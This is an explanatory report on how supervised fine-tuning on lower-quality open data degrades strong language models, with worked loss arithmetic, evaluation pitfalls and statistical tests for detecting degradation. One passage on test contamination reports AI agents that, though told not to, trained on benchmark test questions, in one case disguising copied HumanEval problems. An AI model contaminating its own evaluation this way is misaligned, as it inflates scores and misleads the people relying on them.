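# Loss of Capability When Strong Language Models Are Fine-Tuned on Lower-Quality Open Data

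## What fine-tuning does and what counts as a loss of capability

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model. A developer spends a great deal of money on the first training run and publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further on a much smaller set of examples to improve it at, say, tax law or Python. The most common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to supplied example answers. SFT often improves the model at the intended task, but it can also make the model worse at mathematics, coding, science questions or following instructions.

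### Base models and instruct models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is not trained to recognize a question and answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that turns base models into assistants, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to Jeb Bush, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

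Tülu 3 is an instruct model, meaning its developer has already trained it to follow instructions. This training usually has several stages, and some developers publish the model after each one. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies what such training changes inside a model, lists four public versions of OLMo 2 7B: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the model after final reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

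The starting model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, can be any of these, and its name is easy to misread because model families use different conventions. "Llama-3.2-1B" is a base model whose instruct version adds "-Instruct", while "Qwen3-8B" is an instruct model whose base version adds "-Base".

### How supervised fine-tuning works

The unit of SFT is the demonstration, one prompt with the example answer the model is trained to reproduce. Software puts the two into a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for who is speaking, and runs the model over the whole sequence. At each position in the answer it looks up the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the example. The cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens y₁ to yₙ:

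L = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This is the same loss that the developer used to train the base model, except that, as Lambert points out, the prompt's tokens normally don't count toward it, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

Take the prompt "What is 12 × 12?" with the answer "144.", and suppose the answer splits into three tokens. A model whose answers usually open with a line of working might give these probabilities:

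| Token in the example answer | Probability | Negative logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 144 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| marker that ends the answer | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| whole answer | 0.04 | 3.219 |

The average loss per token is 1.073. Raising e to that power gives the answer's perplexity, 2.92, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. Most of the loss comes from the first token, even though the answer is correct.

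Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that after some steps the probability of "144" has risen to 0.4. Its term in the loss falls to 0.916 and the total to 1.833. Probabilities at one position have to sum to one, so the extra 0.3 came from other openings, including those that begin a written calculation. This is harmless for 12 × 12, but if the shift carries over to problems the model can solve only by writing out the steps, the model will answer fewer of them correctly.

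The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. If the demonstration had read "124", which had a probability of 0.001, that token's loss would have been 6.908 and the push towards it slightly stronger. Training lowers the loss by making the student more like the teacher, the person or model that wrote the demonstrations. Lambert shows this by splitting the cross-entropy into the teacher's own randomness, which training cannot change, and the KL divergence from teacher to student, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The loss is lowest when the student writes exactly as the teacher does, even where the student used to do better.

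### Open data and who wrote it

Open data here means fine-tuning datasets that anyone can download. NuminaMath is a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. People wrote the originals of many solutions for school exams and competitions, and a GPT-4-class model then rewrote them in a step-by-step layout. Language models wrote many of the others from scratch. A Stanford group made Alpaca in 2023 by having an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation answer 52,000 prompts. UltraFeedback contains answers from both strong and weak models, with grades from GPT-4. Its makers meant it for comparing answers, so anyone who runs SFT on all of them also trains on the weak ones.

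Alpaca helped when it was released because its student, the original LLaMA, was a base model with no assistant training, and its teacher was much stronger. A current student has much less to learn from the same text. Lambert thinks that GPT-3.5-class models were not reliable enough to write or supervise training data, and that strong models now write better answers than most people can supply in bulk, so human authorship doesn't guarantee quality either. Base models have also improved. One version of OLMo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning with no SFT in between, which can only work if the base model already solves some problems on its own.

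Alpaca's demonstrations are also much shorter than those in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of worked reasoning. Lambert's round figures give Alpaca about 10 million training tokens, or about 190 per demonstration. OpenThoughts 3 has around 10 billion tokens for a little over a million demonstrations, or thousands per demonstration. A model that already reasons at length will mainly learn from Alpaca to write shorter responses.

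So the same data can help one model and hurt another. *How2Everything* (2026) collected how-to procedures from the web, trained three pairs of models on them, and scored whether the instructions the models then wrote were free of critical failures:

| Model | Starting as base model | Starting as instruct model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.00 → 33.11 | 29.70 → 28.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.54 → 35.20 | 35.34 → 32.45 |
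| OLMo-3-7B | 24.91 → 26.13 | 30.23 → 22.07 |

The base models' scores hardly changed after SFT. Every instruct model's score fell, and the OLMo instruct model ended up below its own base model's starting score. The explanation in *How2Everything* is that SFT imitates one reference procedure per goal, while the test accepts any procedure that works. Shorter answers alone don't explain the losses, because the Qwen3-8B base model's answers shrank by 24 tokens and its score barely changed, while the OLMo instruct model's answers shrank by 27 tokens and its score fell eight points. Reports that SFT on a dataset hurts or helps therefore mean little unless they identify the starting model.

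### Four meanings of "lower quality"

People who call a dataset low-quality may have quite different complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

The answers may be wrong, such as a false final result, code that doesn't run, or an invented fact. They may also be incomplete, as when a solution reaches the right result but skips steps that a reader, or a model learning to produce those steps, would need. Human solutions to competition problems often skip steps because their authors wrote for other experts.

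Training data can also be lower quality because a weaker model wrote the answers. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, on answers from a model half their size, and scores fell on almost all tasks. Both models improved when they were instead trained to prefer these answers over those of a still smaller model. The loss came from imitating the answers, which the paper blames on both the small model's poorer reasoning and its quirks of style, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

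Style is also at issue when the answers are simply unlike the model's own writing. This is not a fault in the answer. An olympiad medallist's proof can be correct, complete and beyond anything the model could produce, and still have a high perplexity for it, because the model would have used other words and another order of steps. At the opposite end are on-policy data, answers sampled from the model being trained, as it currently is; answers from any other source are off-policy. (Usage is loose here. Lambert notes that much of the literature also calls data on-policy when they come from a slightly earlier version of the model.)

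A dataset can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a small model's answer of "144" is correct, while a model's own samples are familiar to it but may be full of errors. Keeping only demonstrations with the right final answer removes most of the wrong ones, but it doesn't fix skipped steps or an unfamiliar style.

### What a lower score can mean

In this report, degradation means that the fine-tuned model scores lower than the starting model on the same test under fair conditions, whatever the cause. Forgetting is degradation on skills or facts that the fine-tuning was not meant to change. Both terms describe scores, and a score can drop even when the model still has the underlying ability.

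*InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three instruct models on 9,600 factual question-and-answer pairs from two domains, then ran five general tests. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on the four tests that required the model to write an answer. The fifth was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge, scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. MMLU scores stayed within three points of their starting values in every setting. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the starting models' usual answers. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers had shortened the most tended to lose the most. Given a writing task that had to be all in lowercase, one of these models returned a single sentence urging people to vote, and began it with a capital letter.

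Much of these models' knowledge was evidently still there but no longer showed. This doesn't show that nothing was damaged, because MMLU scored this way tests knowledge, while the other four tests also required reasoning or instruction following. Determining whether an ability is hidden or erased requires trying to restore it.

Third, the test may be unfair to the new model. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base models with their instruct versions on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no solved examples, the base models consistently scored higher, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the instruct models matched or beat the base models. Researchers who ran only one of these tests would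 have reported either a large loss or none. But the line between an unfair test and an ability that no longer shows isn't sharp, because the test without solved examples is the fair one if the model's users will never supply them.

### How often public fine-tunes lose ability

Researchers set up most of the experiments above themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) looked at models that other people had made and uploaded. Their paper is mainly about a patch that restores refusals of harmful requests, but before testing it they compared public fine-tunes with the instruct model of the same family. They measured four things, including general capability, which they scored as the average of MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

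| Instruct model | Models compared | Its general score | Their mean score | Mean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 16.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 36.5 | 23.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 8.5 |

The main audit covers the twelve small models in the first two rows. All twelve scored below the instruct model on general capability. Ten also scored below it on the average of four measures: general capability, resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, and willingness to answer harmless questions.

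I would not read the 9-point figures as the usual loss from SFT. Han and Takahashi chose their models from those with informative documentation, and they say the average is not an estimate for public fine-tunes in general. Some of the twelve models on the list are also not products of SFT. One of the eight Llama entries is the base model itself. The two smallest losses, 0.6 and 1.9 points, belong to a model trained by reinforcement learning and to one whose maker edited the weights directly to remove refusals. The other nine models lost between 5.4 and 16.9 points.

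The starting models are also in doubt. Han and Takahashi measured how far one weight matrix in each model had moved from its counterpart in the Llama instruct model. The distance is 18.3% for the base model and for two of the fine-tunes, one trained on content-safety data and one on code, but between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five. The two distant fine-tunes were therefore very probably built on the base model. Both score about a point higher than the base model on general capability, so they gained relative to their likely starting model. Excluding these two and the base model, the remaining five Llama fine-tunes lose an average of 7.6 points, which is still a large loss given that the instruct model scores only 16.9.

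The low starting average of 16.9 is below the 25% that blind guessing would get on MMLU's four options, which suggests that many responses failed because of their format. All the models also ran under one shared system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, instead of the layout each was trained with. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from an unfair test. Han and Takahashi call the smallest models' general scores a weak readout and put more trust in the 8B and 27B groups, where all eight fine-tunes again scored lower, by 0.1 to 31.2 points.

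## Testing whether fine-tuning made the model worse

The doubts about Han and Takahashi's audit concern the choice of comparison model and whether the test conditions suit both models. Anyone testing their own fine-tune can control both. These decisions come before scoring because statistics can't fix a comparison that uses the wrong model or prompt.

### Choosing what to compare with

The fine-tuned model should be compared mainly with the model it started from. Both should run on the same software and test files, since the scores in a developer's own report usually come from other prompts and settings. If the starting model is a base model whose developer has also published an instruct version, that version is worth testing too, because a fine-tune can beat its base model and still be worse than the instruct version, which users could have downloaded for free.

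*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how wide that gap can be. It gave AI agents a base model of up to 4 billion parameters, one target benchmark, and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The agents chose the data and training method, and all of them relied mainly on SFT. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The table shows the weighted average over all seven benchmarks and the separate results for three of them: GSM8K, HumanEval (writing short Python functions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options).

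| Models | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' instruct models | 51.1 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 |
| Best agent's models | 23.2 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Base models, solved examples and no chat template | 18.1 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 |
| Base models, standard prompt | 7.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 |

The best agent tripled the base models' average score under the standard prompt (the bottom row), but got less than halfway to the instruct models' average. However, the standard prompt puts every question in a chat template, which base models handle badly. On GPQA, they score far below the 25% expected from guessing. With solved examples and no template, the same base models beat the best agent's models at coding, 31.5 to 24.7. A developer who looked only at results from the standard prompt would conclude that training had nearly doubled the coding score, when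 it may have made the models worse at coding.

Agents have improved since March 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36.4 for the best agent tested, still well short of 51.1. The paper also reports how often training helped at all. This count covers agents using two open models, before and after those models learned from recordings of stronger agents working on RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 training tasks.

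| Agent | Completed a training run (of 28) | Ended above the base score (of 28) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 1 |
| RSI-Dojo-9B | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 | 11 |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 28 | 26 |

RSI-Dojo-9B completed training in 24 combinations and ended above the base score in 15. In at least nine, therefore, training brought no gain on the benchmark it targeted, even though the base score came from the standard prompt and was easy to beat. The published averages can't show whether training made a model worse, because PostTrainBench's official scoring replaces any result below the base model's score with the base model's score.

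### Making the comparison fair

As the table above shows, a chat template can affect a base model's results, so it is sensible to give each model the prompt format it was built for. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) gave instruct models a chat template and asked them to reason step by step. They gave base models a few solved examples, only to teach them the answer format. When they used the chat prompt on models that had received only further text-prediction training on code or mathematics, those models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Most of the loss disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

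Instruct models can be just as sensitive. The GSM8K comparison by Munjal and colleagues, in which base models did better without solved examples, looks like this for three of their eight pairs:

| Model | Base, no examples | Instruct, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Instruct, 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
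| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |

Adding the examples to the prompt reverses the ranking in both Qwen pairs. The Llama base model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 33 points to 4. The Qwen3-8B instruct model gains 28 points with no change to its weights, more than most of the losses people attribute to fine-tuning.

The gap between base and instruct models in this study is much less informative, because the two groups were also tested differently. The scores are pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 answers is right. Munjal and colleagues varied the base models' answers by starting them from different first tokens. For the instruct models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which is so close to zero randomness that most of the samples must have been near-copies. The base models effectively had many more attempts. The instruct models also had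 to put their working and answer into a structured data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. Instruct models also don't always do worse without examples. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, they equaled or beat their base models in all six families, and on several tasks the base models had scored zero.

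Problems with stopping can also make a model seem to have lost capability when it hasn't. Base models often answer a question and then invent the next one, so Harmon and colleagues set stop sequences, strings that end the output as soon as they appear. Fine-tuned models can have the same problem if training never taught them to produce the marker that ends an answer. In a sample of 100 agent runs, Gao and colleagues found 23 in which the trained model failed to stop properly for this reason. Users would notice this fault, but a corrected setting or a short retraining can fix it. Testing the model with a stop sequence added will show whether the answers themselves are still good.

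The length limit needs to be high enough for both models to finish their answers. Harmon and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per answer for nearly all models. If the limit is too low, a model that reasons at length loses points for unfinished answers, and fine-tuning it on short demonstrations can then look like an improvement. Counting how many of each model's answers hit the limit helps detect this problem.

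The program that extracts and grades the answers can also affect the results. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that assigned the right option to a variable and printed it, and others that answered with a number when the test required a letter. A pattern-matching script marks these answers wrong. They had another language model read the answers instead, which corrected some outliers but didn't change the overall trends. However, they showed that model the correct answer, which might lead it to report a match where there is none, so a sample of its decisions needs checking by hand. The choice of grader matters even when the answer is clearly marked. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Munjal and colleagues measured a 10.8-point lead for the Qwen3-14B base model over its instruct version with one grader and a 0.8-point lead with another. One of these graders rejected a correct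 answer of one quarter because the model had typed the fraction with a different formatting command.

### Choosing tests beyond the target skill

A fine-tune for tax law needs a tax-law test, but forgetting by definition shows up elsewhere. A reasonable minimum covers five areas:

- long reasoning, for example AIME competition problems or MATH-500
- code, for example HumanEval, with the programs actually run
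- knowledge, for example GPQA or MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU
- instruction following, for example IFEval, whose instructions a program can check
- safety, for example SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests

In most of these tests, the models should write out their answers, because a test scored by answer probabilities can miss a large loss, as MMLU did in *InstructReplay*. Safety tests work best for comparing two instruct models. Harmon and colleagues use them only for that comparison, because a base model needs solved examples, which would also show it how to behave.

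A test's size matters as much as its subject. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. HumanEval has 164 problems, GSM8K 1,319 and MMLU-Pro about 12,000. A small test may be the only one hard enough, but a loss of a few points on it means little without repeated sampling. Scores can also dip early in training and recover, so the version to test is the one users will get.

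### Scoring item by item

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The starting model gets 610 right and the fine-tuned model 585, a drop of 2.5 points. Whether that is a real loss depends on something the two totals don't reveal, namely how often the models disagree:

| | Starting model right | Starting model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model right | 540 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned model wrong | 70 | 345 |

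The 885 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. That leaves 115 questions that changed: 70 newly wrong and 45 newly right. If the models were equally good, a changed question would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. The chance of 70 or more heads in 115 tosses is

p = Σ C(115, i) / 2¹¹⁵, summed from i = 70 to 115 ≈ 0.013

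This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. The statistician Quinn McNemar worked out the original version in 1947, and *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models. The test is one-sided because the question is whether the model got worse. Standard statistics software computes it as an ordinary binomial test.

The two scores are paired, since both models answered the same 1,000 questions and mostly agreed on them. Accuracy fell from 61% to 58.5% after fine-tuning, and exactly one of the models was right on 11.5% of the questions. The standard error of the 2.5-point drop is therefore √(0.115 − 0.025²)/√1000, or 1.07 points, which gives a 95% range for the loss of roughly 0.4 to 4.6 points. This range is more useful for a decision than the p-value alone. Many people would instead treat the scores as independent and get a standard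 error of √(0.61 × 0.39/1000 + 0.585 × 0.415/1000), or 2.2 points, about twice as large. The drop would then be only 1.14 standard errors (one-sided p ≈ 0.13), and most people would dismiss it as noise.

Kübler and colleagues developed the test for quantized models, whose weights or calculations use fewer bits per number to save memory and time. They didn't try it on SFT, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what changed the model. On about 25,000 questions, they could attribute a 0.79-point drop in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct to real degradation with p below 0.0001, and they detected a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter model. They also reran the unchanged 8B model with randomness switched off. Results still changed on between 1.3% and 2.8% of questions because of rounding differences between runs, software and hardware. About as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong,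 and the test correctly detected no degradation. Some newly wrong answers are therefore normal, and the evidence of degradation is that they outnumber the newly right ones by more than chance would explain.

The same theory gives the number of questions a test needs. If 11.5% of answers change, as in the example, 1,000 questions give about a 75% chance of detecting a true 2.5-point loss at the usual 5% threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point loss requires about 7,100 questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a loss would have to be about 6.6 points or more to have that same chance of being detected. A nonsignificant result on a small test is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning caused no loss.

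Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the test by dropping questions whose results never change when the original model answers them repeatedly with a little randomness. On MMLU-Pro, this removes nearly half the questions and keeps 86% to 89% of the changes that quantization causes. I would be more cautious about doing this after SFT, which can alter a model far more than quantization can. The method would drop any question that the original model always got right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong, and those questions are the clearest evidence of a loss.

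Reasoning models usually run with some randomness, so one answer per question is a noisy measure. Sampling several answers and scoring each question by the share that are correct reduces this noise. Kübler and colleagues then replace the coin-toss calculation with a permutation test. They swap the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions, recompute the difference, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a drop at least as large as the observed one.

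These p-values apply only to one fine-tuned model and don't account for the randomness of training. Testing whether the dataset would cause the same loss again requires several training runs with different random seeds.

### Combining several benchmarks

A developer who runs ten separate tests at the 5% threshold will often find a "loss" in a model that has lost nothing. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the chance of at least one is 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for each. The 2.5-point drop above, with p ≈ 0.013, would not meet that stricter threshold if it were just the worst of ten results. It would still count if the developer had named that benchmark in advance as the one that mattered.

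Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks into one test of whether the model got worse. The pooled test adds up the newly wrong and newly right answers from all the benchmarks and treats them as if they came from a single benchmark. It is the most sensitive of the three when performance drops slightly on every benchmark. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' p-values by comparing −2 Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss, then simulates coin tosses for all the benchmarks to see how often the worst of them would look that bad by chance.

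After SFT, it is better to leave out the target skill and run the max-drop test on the other benchmarks than to pool all the results. SFT is supposed to raise the target score, and in a pooled test those gains cancel losses elsewhere. A model that gained 100 correct answers in mathematics and lost 100 in coding would appear unchanged. Pooling is a natural choice for quantization, which tends to do similar damage on every benchmark.

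### Correcting for lucky guesses

McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains. Harmon and colleagues instead measure forgetting separately from gains because, they argue, learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They report newly wrong answers (forgetting) and newly right answers (which they call backward transfer) as separate shares of all test questions. In the example, these are 7% and 4.5%.

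On multiple-choice tests some of those changes are luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. Every lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy a has lucky guesses on a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the test. With a′ for the accuracy after training and F for the share newly wrong, the correction is:

F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

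F_true = F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative

Newly right answers get the same deduction. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, lucky guesses make up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the original answers, so the deduction, F_chance, is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2%. If 10% of the answers are newly wrong and none are newly right, chance-adjusted forgetting is 8%. (The paper puts it at about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) If 15% are newly wrong and 5% are newly right, accuracy still falls 10 points, but chance-adjusted forgetting is 13% and chance-adjusted gain is 3%.

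The deduction looks too small to me. If training changed nothing, a model that scores 80% on four-option questions both times would be guessing afresh on the 26.7% it doesn't know. It would guess right the first time and wrong the second on 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ of the test, or 5%. The formula deducts only 1.3%, because it multiplies lucky guesses by the 20% error rate on the whole test instead of the 75% error rate on guessed questions. The remaining 3.7% would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

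One safeguard that takes little compute is to test the starting model twice with different random seeds and apply the formula to the two runs. The model is the same in both, so any forgetting the formula gives is the noise level. Harmon and colleagues used at least three seeds and, as a related check, counted only questions on which a model gave consistent results across two seeds. This count and the formula agreed closely on which benchmarks showed more forgetting, so the formula is probably better for comparing models than for measuring absolute amounts of forgetting.

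### How much forgetting is normal

These measures come from a survey that compared models before and after some stage of further training, using nearly 30 such pairs and about 100 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed low to moderate forgetting relative to their base models, along with substantial gains in mathematics. Base models trained on worked reasoning generally showed similar forgetting and larger gains. When the starting model was already an instruct model, the results depended on the amount and range of data. Qwen instruct models trained on small reasoning sets (the s1.1 and LIMO models) showed hardly any forgetting and gained mainly in mathematics. Among models trained on larger datasets, the OpenThinker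 models, trained on a broad mixture, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting, but the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, consistently showed high forgetting and little gain. Part of the OpenCodeReasoner models' forgetting was a failure to answer in the requested format. SFT and reinforcement learning didn't differ systematically, and averaging the old and new weights didn't reliably help.

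Earlier research on training models on one task after another mostly reported severe forgetting, so this is fairly good news about professional training pipelines. It is less reassuring for someone fine-tuning an instruct model on one narrow open dataset, whose situation is closer to OpenCodeReasoner's. Even "moderate" forgetting means that up to one question in five goes from right to wrong. The survey also included no test of writing code and none devoted to instruction following, and its "culture" category, where forgetting was often worst, consists of only two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

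### Test questions in the training data

If the fine-tuning data contain the test questions, a model's score can stay the same while its ability declines, because the fine-tuned model recalls answers that the starting model had to work out.

Rank and colleagues told their agents not to train on test data and still flagged 23 cases of it across five agents. One agent loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Other cases were less direct, and an honest developer could make the same mistakes. CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, an open dataset of coding answers, contains problems derived from HumanEval. The function-calling benchmark in PostTrainBench has its test questions in a subset labeled "train", and one agent repeatedly treated them as training data.

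Searching the training data for test questions before training can catch copies, but simple searches miss a lot. One agent filtered its coding data by looking for the names of HumanEval functions. Another had copied HumanEval problems and added a suffix to each function name, which would hide them from a search for the exact names. The logic, descriptions and test cases were unchanged, so a search for long shared stretches of text, including the test cases, is more likely to find such copies.

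Another check is to test the model on altered questions. MATH-Perturb changes competition problems so that the familiar method no longer works. The Qwen3-14B instruct model scores 84.4 on MATH-500 but 68.1 on the hard version of MATH-Perturb, and Munjal and colleagues take drops like this as support for concerns about memorization. But they don't give the base models' scores on the altered problems, which may just be harder. It is more useful to compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model on both sets of questions. If the two match on the original questions but the fine-tuned model does worse on the altered ones, it has probably lost some ability, and memorized answers are concealing the loss on the original questions.

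### Good scores that don't last through reinforcement learning

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. They usually start RL from the SFT model with the highest score, but Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) show in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that this can be the wrong choice. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO, an RL method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. In one set of experiments starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

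Misleading SFT scores tended to come from training on repeated or easy data. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, SFT scores kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but scores after RL stopped improving after two. Training that model on the shortest examples raised its SFT score faster than training on random ones, but led to a clearly lower score after RL. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more passes gave SFT scores far above the base model's but worse results after RL. In some cases, RL worked better without SFT first.

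Kang and colleagues propose two other measures. One is the SFT loss on demonstrations held back from training. When a model trains too long on the same data, its test score may continue to rise while this loss climbs, and the RL stage then adds less. The other is pass@k with a large k; they use 64. GRPO can only learn from a problem if at least one sampled answer is right, so a model that solves a problem occasionally has something to build on. With n sampled answers to a problem, c of them correct, the estimate is

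pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. A problem with 4 correct answers out of 256 contributes 1.6% to pass@1 but 69% to pass@64. SFT that makes a model more consistent on familiar problems and removes its occasional successes on hard ones will therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@64. Computing both for the starting model as well will expose that trade.

Held-out loss and pass@64 both ranked the models better than the ordinary SFT score did. When Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and passes, the rank correlation with the final result for the Llama model rose from 0.75 with the SFT score to 0.94 with held-out loss and 0.95 with pass@64. When they varied which examples went into training, pass@64 raised it from 0.69 to 0.94. Held-out loss can't be used to compare datasets, because each has its own held-out examples and some are harder to predict. The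 evidence is limited to mathematics and GRPO. Sampling at least 64 long answers per problem also takes a lot of compute, though a single RL run in these experiments took up to five days.

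## Checking for wrong or incomplete answers in the training data

Once a fair test has confirmed that the model has lost capability, the easiest cause to check for is errors in the training answers. The training loss won't reveal these errors because it doesn't measure whether an answer is true.

### Why the loss can fall while accuracy falls

Take a set of questions with two possible answers each. The starting model gives the right answer a probability of 80%. Only 60% of the demonstrations have the right answer, and nothing in the questions shows which ones. The expected loss per answer, before training and after the model has moved to 60%, is:

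before: −(0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.778

after: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

This probability minimizes the loss on these data, so SFT that works perfectly makes this model worse. The loss on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the decline, because they contain the same share of errors. But if the starting model had been right only 40% of the time, the same data would have improved it. The data help only if their answers are more accurate than the starting model's own.

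How much of the damage shows up in a test depends on how the model picks its answers. At a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures below 1 therefore favor whatever is already likely:

| How the model picks its answer | Right before training | Right after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 91% | 66% |
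| Always the most likely answer | 100% | 100% |

The errors in the bottom row have no effect because the right answer is still the more likely one. The right answer can be the most likely even when most of the data are wrong. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones. Each wrong answer then gets only 10%, so the model outputs the right one. If all the wrong demonstrations give the same answer, that answer gets 60% and the model is always wrong.

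*Transcendence* (2024) studies how a model can outperform the experts whose output it learned from. It describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among those experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors be uncorrelated.

Models trained from scratch provide some direct evidence for this. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained models on text that solved the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly, then measured the share of probability they gave the correct answer. A model that only copied the frequencies in the text would give it 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. In larger models, replacing random errors with a false rule that the models could learn lowered the share from 55% to 43%. These effects are modest, and fine-tuning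 a capable model may work differently, but they are in the direction expected from the voting argument.

### The NuminaMath comparison

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, show how much capability a strong model can lose when trained on a widely used open dataset. They trained base models for eight passes on about 20,000 mathematics problems, using three versions of the answers. The first version used NuminaMath's own solutions, which they describe as typically short and of mixed quality, with some missing steps. The second used step-by-step solutions from Qwen3-32B, keeping only those whose final answer a program had confirmed. The third put Qwen3-32B's long chain of thought before those same solutions. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA.

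| Starting model and training answers | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, untrained | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, solution only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, with chain of thought | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 76.8 | 29.1 | 39.7 | 54.8 |
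| NuminaMath | 72.5 | 7.9 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, solution only | 77.4 | 31.8 | 45.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, with chain of thought | 90.1 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 56.6 |

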